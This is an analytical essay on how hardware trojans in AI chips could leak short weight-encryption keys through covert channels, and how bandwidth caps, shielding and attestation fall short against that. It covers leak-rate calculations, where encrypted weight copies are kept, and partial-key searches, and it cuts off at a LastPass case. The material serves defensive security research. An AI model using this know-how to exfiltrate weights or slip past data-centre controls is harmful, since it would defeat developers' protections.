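# Leaking Weight-Encryption Keys Instead of Weights Through Hardware Trojans

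## Background on encrypted weights, keys and hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit that an attacker adds to a chip during design or manufacture. In a processor that runs large AI models, such a circuit would be close to a valuable target, the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what the model can do. Weights run to terabytes, and a small hidden circuit has few ways to move that much data out of a guarded data centre unnoticed. But well-guarded weights are stored encrypted, and the key that decrypts them is typically 32 bytes long. If an attacker can copy the encrypted file by ordinary hacking, the circuit has to leak only the key. How serious the threat is depends on which key is on which chip and what that key decrypts.

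### Weights and their size

A neural network multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, adds up the results and passes them on through many layers. Training sets those numbers. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts all of a model's learnable parameters as weights, including the biases, which the network adds rather than multiplies. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Misusing stolen weights costs little by comparison. A thief needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its layers), which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the structure of the weights themselves. The thief also avoids any monitoring and restrictions the developer had built around its own service.

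The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, a common format in training, and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on a further-trained version of the same size. The K3 download uses a 4-bit format and totals about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, most of them around 16 gigabytes, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026). The space beyond 1.4 terabytes presumably holds scaling factors and parts of the model stored at higher precision.

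K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a word or fragment of a word). This saves computation but doesn't help a thief much, because the next token may use a different part of the network, so the thief still needs the whole file. The companies behind the strongest closed models don't publish parameter counts. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. One byte per parameter, or a terabyte per trillion parameters, is a good enough estimate for everything that follows.

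### Encryption, data keys and wrapping keys

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext that looks random to anyone without the key. In symmetric encryption the same key encrypts and decrypts. The data key is the key that directly encrypts a model's stored weights. It is usually 256 bits long, so it has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need on the order of 10^51 years to find the right one, so guessing the key is not a practical way to steal encrypted weights.

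That safety depends on the whole key staying secret, since each leaked bit halves the number of candidates. If 216 of the 256 bits leaked, about a trillion possibilities would remain, and an ordinary computer could find the key by trying them all within hours.

For large files, the usual method generates a long stream of random-looking bits from the key and combines it with the plaintext. The standard cipher, AES, works on blocks of 16 bytes. If P_i is the i-th block of plaintext and C_i the matching block of ciphertext, then

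C_i = P_i ⊕ E_K(N, i)

Here E_K is the cipher under key K, N is a nonce, and ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation, which outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. Applying the same stream a second time restores the plaintext, so decryption is the same calculation run on the ciphertext. Each plaintext bit produces one ciphertext bit, so the ciphertext is about as long as the plaintext.

The nonce ("number used once") makes the stream different for every file or chunk. It need not be secret, but it must never repeat under the same key. If two files shared both key and nonce, anyone with both ciphertexts could combine them to cancel out the stream and learn how the plaintexts differ.

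Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short check value computed with the key, so that the recipient can detect any alteration. In AES-GCM, a widely used scheme, the nonce normally takes 12 bytes and the tag 16. Encrypting a 16-gigabyte file of weights would therefore add 28 bytes, and encrypting all 96 files of Kimi K3 would add less than 3 kilobytes. These additions don't hinder a thief who has the key, because nonces and tags aren't secret and are normally kept with the ciphertext. The thief can even use a tag to check whether a candidate key is the right one. However, ciphertext looks random and won't compress, so the thief has to transfer the full terabyte or more.

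If the data key were stored unencrypted next to the data, anyone who copied both could read the data. Organisations therefore commonly use envelope encryption, in which a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The wrapping key is kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs encryption internally and is designed never to release its most important keys.

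Suppose a developer wants to store a 1.5-terabyte model. The developer's software generates a random 32-byte data key, encrypts the weights with it, and sends the key to the module. The module encrypts the data key under the wrapping key and returns a wrapped key of a few dozen bytes. The developer saves the wrapped key beside the ciphertext and erases the plain data key. When a server later needs to load the model, it sends the wrapped key to the module, which checks the server's permissions, unwraps the data key and returns it to the server.

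This arrangement lets the developer replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte, and it lets one well-defended device protect thousands of data keys. But a hardware security module is far too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights, so the data key ordinarily has to leave the module. During decryption, the key sits in plaintext on another machine's chips, which the module doesn't protect.

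### Where the weights become readable

Large models run on accelerators, chips designed to do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). An ordinary processor, called the host CPU, feeds them data. A modern accelerator keeps its working data in on-package memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips sealed in the same package as the accelerator's processor. K3 is too big for any single accelerator. Its developer recommends running it on 64 or more, as 爱范儿 noted, or roughly 24 gigabytes of weights per chip if the weights are divided evenly.

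Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on AI chips, that an attacker can tap the wires between a processor and a separate memory module, but can't do so when both are in one package. Some security analyses therefore count on-package memory as trusted, just like the processor. This is reasonable when the attacker is using a probe, but much less so when the threat is a trojan, because a trojan is already inside the package.

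A chip needs the weights in plaintext to do arithmetic with them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation directly on ciphertext, would remove this requirement, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI models. The weights are therefore decrypted either inside the accelerator or shortly before they reach it.

Confidential computing is an attempt to protect data during this exposed stage. The hardware sets aside an isolated area, a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system cannot read and in which debugging tools don't work. The isolated area may be a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. For AI there are two broad designs. In one, the data key goes to the accelerator, which decrypts the weights itself. In the other, a trusted environment on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them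 again for the trip to the accelerator, under a short-lived session key. The difference matters a great deal here, because in the second design the data key never enters the accelerator at all. (Nvidia's H100, the best-studied GPU with these features, handles several different keys.)

Attestation is how a machine proves to a remote party that it is running such an environment. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual process. The hardware produces a report containing measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, operating system and application code. It signs the report with an attestation key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. Because the measurements describe software, they can all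 match the expected values even if someone has altered the underlying circuitry.

A key release service gives a data key only to hardware that has passed attestation. In the system that Bartock and colleagues built, software in the trusted environment creates a public and a private key and includes the public key in its attestation evidence. The service checks the evidence against its policy and fetches the data key. It then encrypts the data key with a fresh wrapping key, and encrypts the wrapping key with the public key. Only the holder of the private key can reverse these steps and recover the data key inside the trusted environment, where the model can then load. Bartock and colleagues state in their draft that the key never appears in plaintext outside this environment during "normal operation", which does not include operation on a sabotaged chip.

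### Hardware trojans and the channels they use

The most important facts about a trojan are where it was inserted, what triggers it and what it then does. Lee and colleagues describe how opportunities to insert one have multiplied as chip companies buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms and send finished designs to outside foundries for manufacture. The attacker could therefore work at a supplier, inside the design process or at the foundry, and the company whose name is on the chip may not know about the trojan.

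The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan. Manufacturers test their chips after fabrication, but these tests exercise normal functions and can miss a trojan that acts only under rare conditions. Such a trojan is also hard to detect once the chip is in use. An active trojan might corrupt results, disable the device or leak information, but only leaks matter for the theft of weights.

A side channel is an unintended leak of information through a physical or measurable by-product of computation, such as power consumption, timing or electromagnetic radiation. For example, a circuit's power draw depends partly on the data passing through it, so someone who measures the power closely enough can work backwards towards the data. AI accelerators are difficult to attack this way because they do many calculations at once and follow fixed schedules. Lee and colleagues note that an observer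 often sees only aggregate quantities, such as the total time a layer takes. These can still reveal something useful, but individual values are much harder to recover.

A covert channel is a hidden path that somebody creates on purpose to send information out. It may use the same physical quantity as a side channel. Power consumption that happens to vary with the data is a side channel, while power consumption that a trojan deliberately varies to transmit a key is a covert channel. An eavesdropper on a side channel can only use the information that happens to leak, but the designer of a covert channel can choose the few bits that matter and repeat them until the receiver has them right. The difficulty of side-channel attacks on accelerators therefore does not imply that a trojan would have as much difficulty. A covert channel can also be too slow to leak a terabyte of weights and still leak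 a key.

How much protection a developer should have depends on who is attacking. RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system can probably withstand: amateurs (SL1), professional hackers taking easy opportunities (SL2), criminal syndicates and insiders (SL3), routine operations by leading state hacking agencies (SL4), and the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5). Its benchmark for SL4 includes confidential computing and hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave weight storage. Only SL5, which RAND considered unattainable in 2024, restricts hardware to parts developed in-house or by an extremely reliable source.

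## Why leaking a key can replace leaking the weights

RAND's 2024 report makes the core argument in an appendix on ways to steal weights. RAND writes that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the weights are huge and side channels carry very little information. But RAND adds that a side channel could still carry a key that decrypts the weights or lets the thief pass as someone with permission to fetch them. In one of RAND's examples, Daniel Genkin and colleagues extracted decryption keys from outside the room with equipment that cost $3,000. RAND also warns that GPUs, being fairly new, may leak cryptographic information through temperature, sound or power consumption.

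Leaking the weights still looks infeasible for large models. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, reviewed the research on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. Researchers have recovered the weights of simple networks from small devices, but Rakin knows of no side channel that can reliably do the same for a model with billions of parameters. He suggests that attackers will settle for coarse information, such as the signs of the weights or how many are zero, and use it to train an imitation. A thief with the key and the encrypted weights can recover the exact weights without training anything.

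The size of model weights makes them hard to steal, but it does not protect the key that encrypts them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte and it is hard to smuggle one out. The same report warns that attackers can use side channels to infer encryption keys, which weakens the case for relying on size.

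RAND's remark concerns side channels, and RAND lists tampering with GPU hardware separately, as a supply-chain attack. The remark extends easily to trojans, because a trojan's designer can choose what it sends. Getting a malicious circuit into the right chip is the hard part for the attacker, and it costs far more than $3,000.

### The five premises

For a leaked key to be as good as leaked weights, five things have to be true:

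1. The weights exist somewhere as ciphertext under a short key.
2. The attacker can take a copy of that ciphertext.
3. The trojan sits where the key to that ciphertext appears in the clear.
4. Some channel carries the key from the trojan to a receiver that the attacker controls.
5. The key that leaks matches the ciphertext that the attacker took.

The attacker needs all five, so a defender can stop the attack by reliably breaking any one of them. But they can happen at different times. A thief can copy the ciphertext and wait years for the key, or collect the key first and then look for the ciphertext.

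Developers who follow good security practice encrypt their weights under a short key. Storing the weights unencrypted is less safe, since a thief who copies the file needs no key. Encryption shrinks the secret from a terabyte to 32 bytes, which are easier to guard but also easier to leak.

Whether an attacker can take the ciphertext depends on ordinary network security, including any limit on outbound bandwidth. The argument is probably most open to challenge on this point.

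*Patching FPGAs* (2024) provides good evidence that a trojan can reach a key in use. It describes a trojan in the encryption hardware of OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust. When active, the trojan replaces one block of normal ciphertext with the secret key, encrypted under a key known only to the attacker. An AES-128 key is exactly as long as an AES block, so the whole key fits in one block of what looks like ordinary output. The attack works whether the key comes from software or from OpenTitan's protected key storage, because the cipher circuit has to receive the key in order to use it. However, the replaced block no longer decrypts properly, so the legitimate recipient will easily notice. The trojan also attacked a small security chip, and an AI accelerator may handle its keys quite differently.

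Trojans that leak keys are well known in the research literature. Trust-Hub, a public collection of test circuits, includes a family of them in encryption hardware. According to *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023), where "accelerators" means cipher circuits and not AI chips, these trojans send out secret data through output pins, power consumption, leakage currents or a faint radio signal. The paper's method detected the trojans in its tests by mathematically checking properties of the circuit design. This is promising for chip designers, but much less useful to a company that buys finished chips and never sees the design, or to a designer whose foundry altered the circuit afterwards.

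A leaked key is useful only if it decrypts the ciphertext the thief has. Suppose a thief copies an encrypted weight file from storage, and a trojan in a GPU leaks the session key that protects traffic between the GPU and its host CPU. The thief still can't read the file, because decrypting it requires the data key. The session key would only help someone who had also recorded the traffic it protected.

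### How much information the thief is missing

Information theory gives a precise version of the claim that a key can stand in for the weights. Let W be the weights, K the key and C the ciphertext, including its nonces and tags. The conditional entropy H(W | C) is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone who already has C would still need in order to know W. Decryption turns K and C into W with no uncertainty left over, so H(W | K, C) = 0. It follows that

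H(W | C) ≤ H(W, K | C) = H(K | C) + H(W | K, C) = H(K | C) ≤ H(K)

The first inequality holds because learning both the weights and the key takes at least as much information as learning the weights alone. The next step splits that total into the information needed to learn the key and the information then still needed to learn the weights, which is zero because the key decrypts the ciphertext. The last inequality holds because seeing the ciphertext can't increase uncertainty about the key. For a randomly chosen 256-bit key, H(K) is 256 bits, so a thief who holds the ciphertext needs at most 256 more bits to recover the weights, however large the model is.

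The key is useless without the ciphertext. The developer generates the key at random, independently of the weights, so a thief who has only the key learns nothing about the weights (H(W | K) = H(W)).

The bound overstates how much information must leak. Almost certainly, only one key decrypts a terabyte of ciphertext into something resembling a neural network, so H(K | C) is close to zero. In principle, a thief with unlimited computing power could try every key and recognise the right one without any leak. The weights are protected only because that search would take an infeasible amount of computation.

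A trillion parameters at one byte each come to 8 × 10^12 bits, about thirty billion times the size of a 256-bit key. Over a channel that carries 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second, leaking the weights would take about 254 years, while leaking the key would take about a quarter of a second. Even at one bit per hour, the whole key would leak within eleven days.

Real channels introduce errors, and one wrong bit in an AES key turns the decrypted file into noise, but correcting the errors adds little transmission time. Suppose a channel flips one bit in ten at random. Its capacity, the highest rate at which a code can send data reliably, is 1 − H₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits per bit sent, where H₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. In theory, sending a 256-bit key would take about 480 bits. Practical codes are less efficient, but even ten times as many bits would take less than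 five seconds at 1 kilobit per second.

The thief may also need to know which key has arrived. A 32-bit label can tell about four billion keys apart. Adding one to the key and doubling the total for error correction gives a message of 576 bits, still under a second's worth. The thief could even do without labels. If each of the 96 files in a model like Kimi K3 had its own key, matching 96 unlabelled keys to 96 files would take at most 9,216 trial decryptions, which is nothing for a computer. (Using many keys does have other effects on this attack.)

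An incomplete leak can be enough too, since a thief who lacks only 40 of the 256 bits can try all 2^40 possibilities. Each trial can be quick because weight files tend to begin predictably, so the thief only has to decrypt the first few bytes. Each additional missing bit doubles the search time. If 2^40 trials took one machine three hours, 60 missing bits would take it about 360 years, or a thousand such machines about four months. With 80 missing bits, the search would again be impractical. Trying all the possibilities can also correct errors in unknown positions, since a 256-bit key with up to five wrong bits has only about nine billion possible corrections. A defence that only makes the channel unreliable or cuts off the last part of the message therefore achieves little.

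### An experiment that leaked weights over Wi-Fi

If a model is small enough, its weights can be leaked directly. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, built a trojan for wireless devices that run their own AI models. It reads the weights from memory and hides them in the device's normal Wi-Fi transmissions. Every Wi-Fi frame, or packet of transmitted data, opens with a preamble, a fixed signal that helps the receiver detect the frame and synchronise with it. The trojan encodes one byte of the weights per frame in the pattern of frequencies it slightly weakens in the preamble. An ordinary receiver discards the preamble after synchronising, but an eavesdropper within Wi-Fi range, typically 30 to 50 metres indoors, can keep it and read the byte.

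The trojan's signal has to be subtle enough to stay hidden but strong enough for the eavesdropper to read. Barbaza and colleagues measured this trade-off with two programmable radio boards, one as the infected device and one as the eavesdropper. At the strength they chose, the infected device's legitimate communication had the same error rate as a clean device's. With the trojan, the transmitter design used 32 per cent of the logic circuits on the board's programmable chip, up from 31 per cent.

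The time needed to leak a model depends on how often the device sends frames. At a high Wi-Fi speed with full-sized frames, one complete exchange takes about 322 microseconds, so the trojan leaks about 3,105 bytes per second. Barbaza and colleagues calculated the following times for one pass through each of their five models:

| Model | Task | Size | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit version | Recognising handwritten digits | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
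| LeNet-5, 32-bit version | Recognising handwritten digits | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Detecting objects | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes |
| Spiking network | Recognising gestures | 17 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifying images | 21.9 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

The experiments measured the error rate and its effect on the stolen models, not how long the leaks took. With a strong signal, the eavesdropper got fewer than one bit in a hundred million wrong, and a single pass gave a copy of every model that was as accurate as the original. Near the weakest signal that supports fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong, and every stolen model except the 8-bit LeNet-5 became much less accurate. Receiving the weights nine times and taking a majority vote on each bit brought the error rate back below one in a hundred million, but would lengthen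 the theft of MobileNetV3-Large to nearly 18 hours.

A 256-bit key would fit into 32 frames on the same channel and take about 10 milliseconds to send. With the weaker signal, a single copy would arrive without errors about 84 per cent of the time. A majority vote over three copies would almost always give the right key, and sending all three would take about 31 milliseconds. The channel can steal a phone-sized model in an afternoon, but sending a terabyte of weights just once would take a little over ten years, so it is too slow to steal the raw weights of a frontier model.

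Barbaza and colleagues point out that before they leaked a model through such a channel, researchers had generally used these channels to leak cryptographic keys. Leaking a key is easier than leaking a model.

The experiment is weaker evidence about data centres. The boards had no room for an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside and didn't show a trojan taking them from a working AI chip. Servers in a data centre mostly communicate over cables and may have no radio transmitter to hijack. Defenders could also detect the covert channel with a neural network trained to recognise such channels in radio signals, although Barbaza and colleagues expect the network to be unreliable against channels missing from its training data.

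### Whether slow leaks can be tolerated

A defender might decide to accept leaks that are too slow to carry the weights. The most developed case for this is *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It imagines an international agreement on AI in which a verifier places monitoring devices, called network taps, on the cables of a rival country's data centre. The taps are pointless if the owner can send data around them, but stopping every possible leak would be extremely expensive, so MIRI proposes to tolerate a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than three years to move in or out.

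This tolerance makes the defences much cheaper. MIRI relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate C of a channel with frequency range B and signal-to-noise ratio SNR:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

A verifier can lower the rate by weakening the signal with metal enclosures and filters, or by adding noise with jammers. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second, the signal has to be about 62 decibels below the noise, or roughly 1.4 million times weaker. MIRI expects a mix of enclosures, filters, jamming, sensors and inspections to achieve this kind of limit for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the monitored computers. The estimate comes from a three-week research project, and MIRI wants someone to build and attack a prototype before anyone relies on it.

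The argument is mostly sound for MIRI's purposes. When a model is trained across many machines in the usual way, the machines repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model itself, and a few kilobits per second is far too slow for that. Low bandwidth is a weaker barrier to secretly running a model, and MIRI calls such bandwidths only "borderline useless" for running a model spread over several sites. If one enclosed group of chips can hold the whole model, 5 kilobits per second is enough to send out about 600 characters of text every second. That could serve a handful of secret users but would use a tiny fraction of what a large cluster can produce. MIRI would add further obstacles, such as periodically wiping the machines' memory.

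Short keys don't help a data centre owner who wants to smuggle out a secretly trained model. The owner can choose the encryption key in advance, so it doesn't need to be leaked. The difficulty is getting such a large amount of data past the taps, whether or not it is encrypted.

A thief, by contrast, may already have obtained the encrypted weights by another route, and then needs to leak only the key. At the rate in MIRI's example, a 256-bit key takes a twentieth of a second to leak, instead of three years. The argument for tolerating slow leaks therefore fails whenever the defender is protecting a small secret that unlocks a large file stored elsewhere. MIRI does distinguish its problem from ordinary secret-keeping. A country that wants to stay inside an agreement loses if inspectors catch it once, so every extra chance of detection helps the verifier. But a thief who has both the key and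 the file can decrypt the weights even if the victim finds the trojan soon afterward.

MIRI's survey of published experiments shows that even a slow channel can leak a key. The slowest experiments sent data magnetically at 5 and 40 bits per second through metal shielding that blocks ordinary radio waves. Another modulated a computer's power consumption to send 1 kilobit per second along its power line. The fastest attack on unmodified hardware used radio emissions from ordinary memory chips and reached 100 kilobits per second through a concrete wall. The table compares these rates with MIRI's example and the Wi-Fi trojan.

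| Channel | Bits per second | A terabyte of weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, through a shielded bag | 5 | 51,000 years | 51 seconds |
| Magnetic, through a metal cage | 40 | 6,300 years | 6 seconds |
| Power line | 1,000 | 254 years | 0.26 seconds |
| MIRI's example of a tolerable leak | 5,000 | 51 years | 0.05 seconds |
| Wi-Fi preamble | 25,000 | 10 years | 0.01 seconds |
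| Radio from memory chips | 100,000 | 2.5 years | 0.003 seconds |

These experiments mostly used software on ordinary machines, and some worked only at very short range. The receiver for the 5-bit channel, for example, was 12.5 centimetres away. An attacker still has to get a receiver close enough and keep it hidden, which may be much harder than reaching the necessary speed. But MIRI leaves magnetic and thermal channels out of its defences because they are slow, and they are still fast enough to leak a key.

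Tightening the limit enough to protect a key would also be impractical. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking in full over a year, the defender would have to keep the combined rate of all covert channels below one bit every 34 hours, which is about 600 million times stricter than 5 kilobits per second. On a channel one gigahertz wide, the signal would have to be about 143 decibels below the noise instead of 62. Even then, the thief would be close to success towards the end of the year, when a search could supply the last few dozen bits.

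AI companies have small secrets besides keys, including the techniques behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) on protecting these techniques, notes that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A bandwidth limit of a few kilobits per second does little to protect an idea that fits on one page.

Despite the tolerance for slow leaks, the verification system that MIRI's defences are meant to serve is designed with theft in mind. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes that the verifier may itself try to steal weights, and it considers leaks as small as one bit. A malicious monitoring device could reveal one bit to the verifier each time it deliberately produced a wrong result, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how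 many such faults to allow. If the device somehow obtained a data key, one fault a day would leak the whole key in 256 days.

Cankaya's system also doesn't let confidential data leave the facility, "not even in encrypted form", and sends the verifier only hashes, which are short fingerprints that don't reveal the data. A verifier with a stolen key would therefore get no ciphertext from the monitoring equipment to decrypt. But this rule covers only what the verification system sends out, so the data centre's owner may still copy encrypted weights to backups and other sites, where a thief could look for them.

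## Whether the encrypted weights can be stolen separately

A leaked key is useful only to someone who has the matching ciphertext, so a thief must also copy the encrypted weights. A thief could probably do this at most developers, because they keep many copies in places they chose for capacity and speed. A few very strict facilities might be able to prevent it.

### Where the ciphertext is

AI data centres keep much of their data in object storage, which holds each file as a separate unit. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, describe it as the backbone of AI data storage, partly because many machines can read from it at once at high speed. A developer needs that speed to load a large model onto many servers, but it also lets a thief with a stolen login copy the weights quickly. If the developer encrypted the weights before storing them, the thief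 gets ciphertext, probably with the wrapped data key beside it. If the storage service does the encrypting, it usually decrypts the file for anyone with the right login, so the thief doesn't need a trojan.

Training creates more copies of the weights because training software frequently saves checkpoints, snapshots of the weights from which a run can resume after a hardware failure. Guo and Tomlinson say such failures happen daily and sometimes hourly in the largest data centres. A late checkpoint may be almost as good as the finished model. RAND warns that security teams may not know about leftover checkpoints, backups, or copies that a researcher meant to delete. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this is likely to become rarer.

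Some developers also hand over ciphertext on purpose. NVIDIA has published a design for running a company's private model on a customer's own premises. The model arrives fully encrypted, and the customer's hardware must pass attestation before running it. The customer can't read the weights, but it or anyone who breaks into its network can presumably copy the encrypted files. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the encrypted weights travel inside a container image, a standard package of software and data. The customer's trusted environment may fetch the image only after attestation. This is stricter, but whoever runs the server that stores the images could still copy them.

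| Where the ciphertext is | Who could copy it |
|---|---|
| Object storage | Storage administrators, or anyone with a stolen login or a wrongly granted permission |
| Backups | Backup administrators, an outside backup provider, or intruders in a less guarded network |
| Training checkpoints | Engineers and researchers on the training run, or anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Links between data centres | Anyone who can reach the cable or the network equipment along it |
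| Shipped drives | Couriers, warehouse staff and technicians at either end |
| Discarded disks | Disposal contractors, or whoever finds or buys the disk |
| Customers' servers | The customer, its cloud provider, or intruders in either network |

Other kinds of data have already leaked from several of these places. RAND cites attackers who took user data from Uber's backups, which were stored less securely than the main database, and several companies that threw away hard drives without destroying the data on them. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token gave wider permissions than intended. That is about 24 times the size of the Kimi K3 download, so a file's size doesn't protect it from this kind of mistake. The exposed data included backups of employees' computers that contained keys and passwords.

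The encrypted copies of the weights aren't all encrypted under the same key. Someone who taps a link between data centres records traffic encrypted under the link's own session keys. If the sender had already encrypted the weights under the data key, the thief would need both the session keys and the data key. The link between a CPU and a GPU also uses separate keys. Backups and object storage are more useful to a thief who expects to obtain the data key, because they're more likely to hold files encrypted directly under it.

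### Why owners guard ciphertext less strictly

Encryption is meant to make it safe to put data where other people might see it, and security rules reflect this. At its second security level, RAND forbids sending weights over public channels unless they are encrypted. The US government requires special protection for cables leaving the secure rooms where it handles intelligence, but only if the traffic is unencrypted.

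That second example comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published as a first draft (version 0.1) in March 2026. They published it for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029.

Guarding ciphertext less strictly makes sense while the key is safe, because the ciphertext looks like random bytes without it. But the key has to stay secret for as long as the weights matter, on every chip that handles it. If a trojan leaks the data key, every copy encrypted under that key is no better protected than if it had never been encrypted, including copies the owner lost track of years earlier.

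Thiergart and colleagues are stricter about cables. They require hardened conduits and alarms for all traffic, encrypted or not, that leaves the secure area from the machines holding the weights. On links between facilities, they also require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic. They still list as an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe against a state attacker.

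### What an outbound bandwidth cap stops

The SL5 Standard's main protection against bulk theft is a cap on outbound bandwidth. Systems with direct access to the most sensitive models sit in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated group of machines inside a single facility. The enclave is part of a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so the cap holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave owners to choose the cap based on the size of their models and the attackers they expect, and the draft lists specific thresholds as an open question.

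In 2024, RAND suggested an example limit for its fourth level that caps all continuous outbound traffic at 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. At that rate, the ciphertext would take 20 years to leave, but a 256-bit key would take 0.02 seconds. A stricter example, for a server on which researchers run their own code, allows 400 kilobytes an hour. The ciphertext would then take about 285 years, and the key about 0.3 seconds.

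A cap is somewhat better at stopping the theft of ciphertext than of plaintext. RAND points out that a thief who can read the weights might take only a 4-bit version, or only a quarter of a model that uses different parts of its network for different inputs. It therefore advises owners to set the cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. A thief with only the ciphertext can't convert a 16-bit model to 4 bits, because that requires reading the weights. Such a thief could still copy only particular files, unless the owner used a form of encryption that makes partial copies useless.

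Owners with several sites need to count the data that can leave all of them combined. RAND allows several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights. If 20 sites held identical encrypted files and each could send out 5 per cent of its file a year, a thief with access to all of them could take a different twentieth from each and have the whole encrypted model within a year.

Thiergart and colleagues say their cap assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and that owners need other controls where this is false. It is false for keys, since a 32-byte key is smaller than almost any useful output. Their other protections for keys include separate storage on the accelerator, an emphasis on two-person approval for operations involving keys, and shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels. Shielding would hinder a trojan that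 transmits by radio, but not one that hides the key in traffic the owner allows out. Thiergart and colleagues accept that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture could bypass every other security mechanism.

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits were an extremely useful way to prevent theft and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming that work.

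Both sides have a point about how much a bandwidth limit would hamper a facility, because that depends on what the facility is for. RAND's example limit of 12,700 bits per second allows about 1,600 characters of uncompressed text per second. If a chatbot writes 200 characters a second for each user, the facility could serve eight people at once, or perhaps a few dozen with compression. That is far too few for a public service. The limit is much more workable for a company that mainly uses its models for its own research, which is the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. Even there they expect bandwidth to be scarce, and they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its responses and combining results before sending them.

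As its supporters say, the cap limits bulk copying through the capped connection, whether or not the data is encrypted. But it doesn't protect encrypted copies stored elsewhere, and a key small enough to send through the capped connection can be used to decrypt them.

### Weights on shipped drives

Companies sometimes have to move weights between sites, and a capped network connection is too slow for this. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, with "appropriate physical safeguards" that the draft doesn't specify. This keeps the cap intact but puts the full ciphertext in a vehicle.

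The Kimi K3 download would fit on one portable drive. At 500 megabytes per second, copying it would take about 52 minutes. The owner would notice a missing drive, but might not notice if someone copied it and put it back. Tamper-evident packaging, escorts and a short journey would make secret copying harder. Guarding a few shipments a year seems manageable for a company with this much at stake.

Frequent shipments would be harder to guard. The rule could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate that such sites might exchange updates on physical media once a day. That would mean hundreds of shipments a year. Each would contain only changes to the weights, but a thief with one full copy might be able to use the changes to reconstruct later versions.

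RAND's written requirements are stricter. At its highest security level, removable media leaving an isolated network can hold at most 1 per cent as much data as the full weights. Several people must approve each removal, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month by all routes combined. The monthly limit would still let a one-terabyte model out in 20 months, so the protection depends mostly on human approval. The full weights may leave only inside a tamper-resistant device that can run the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, which makes encrypted drives the more practical option for now.

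### The LastPass breach

The 2022 breach of LastPass, a password manager, shows how a thief can collect keys and ciphertext from different places. LastPass kept encrypted backups of its customers' password vaults with a commercial cloud provider, and only a few employees had access to the keys.

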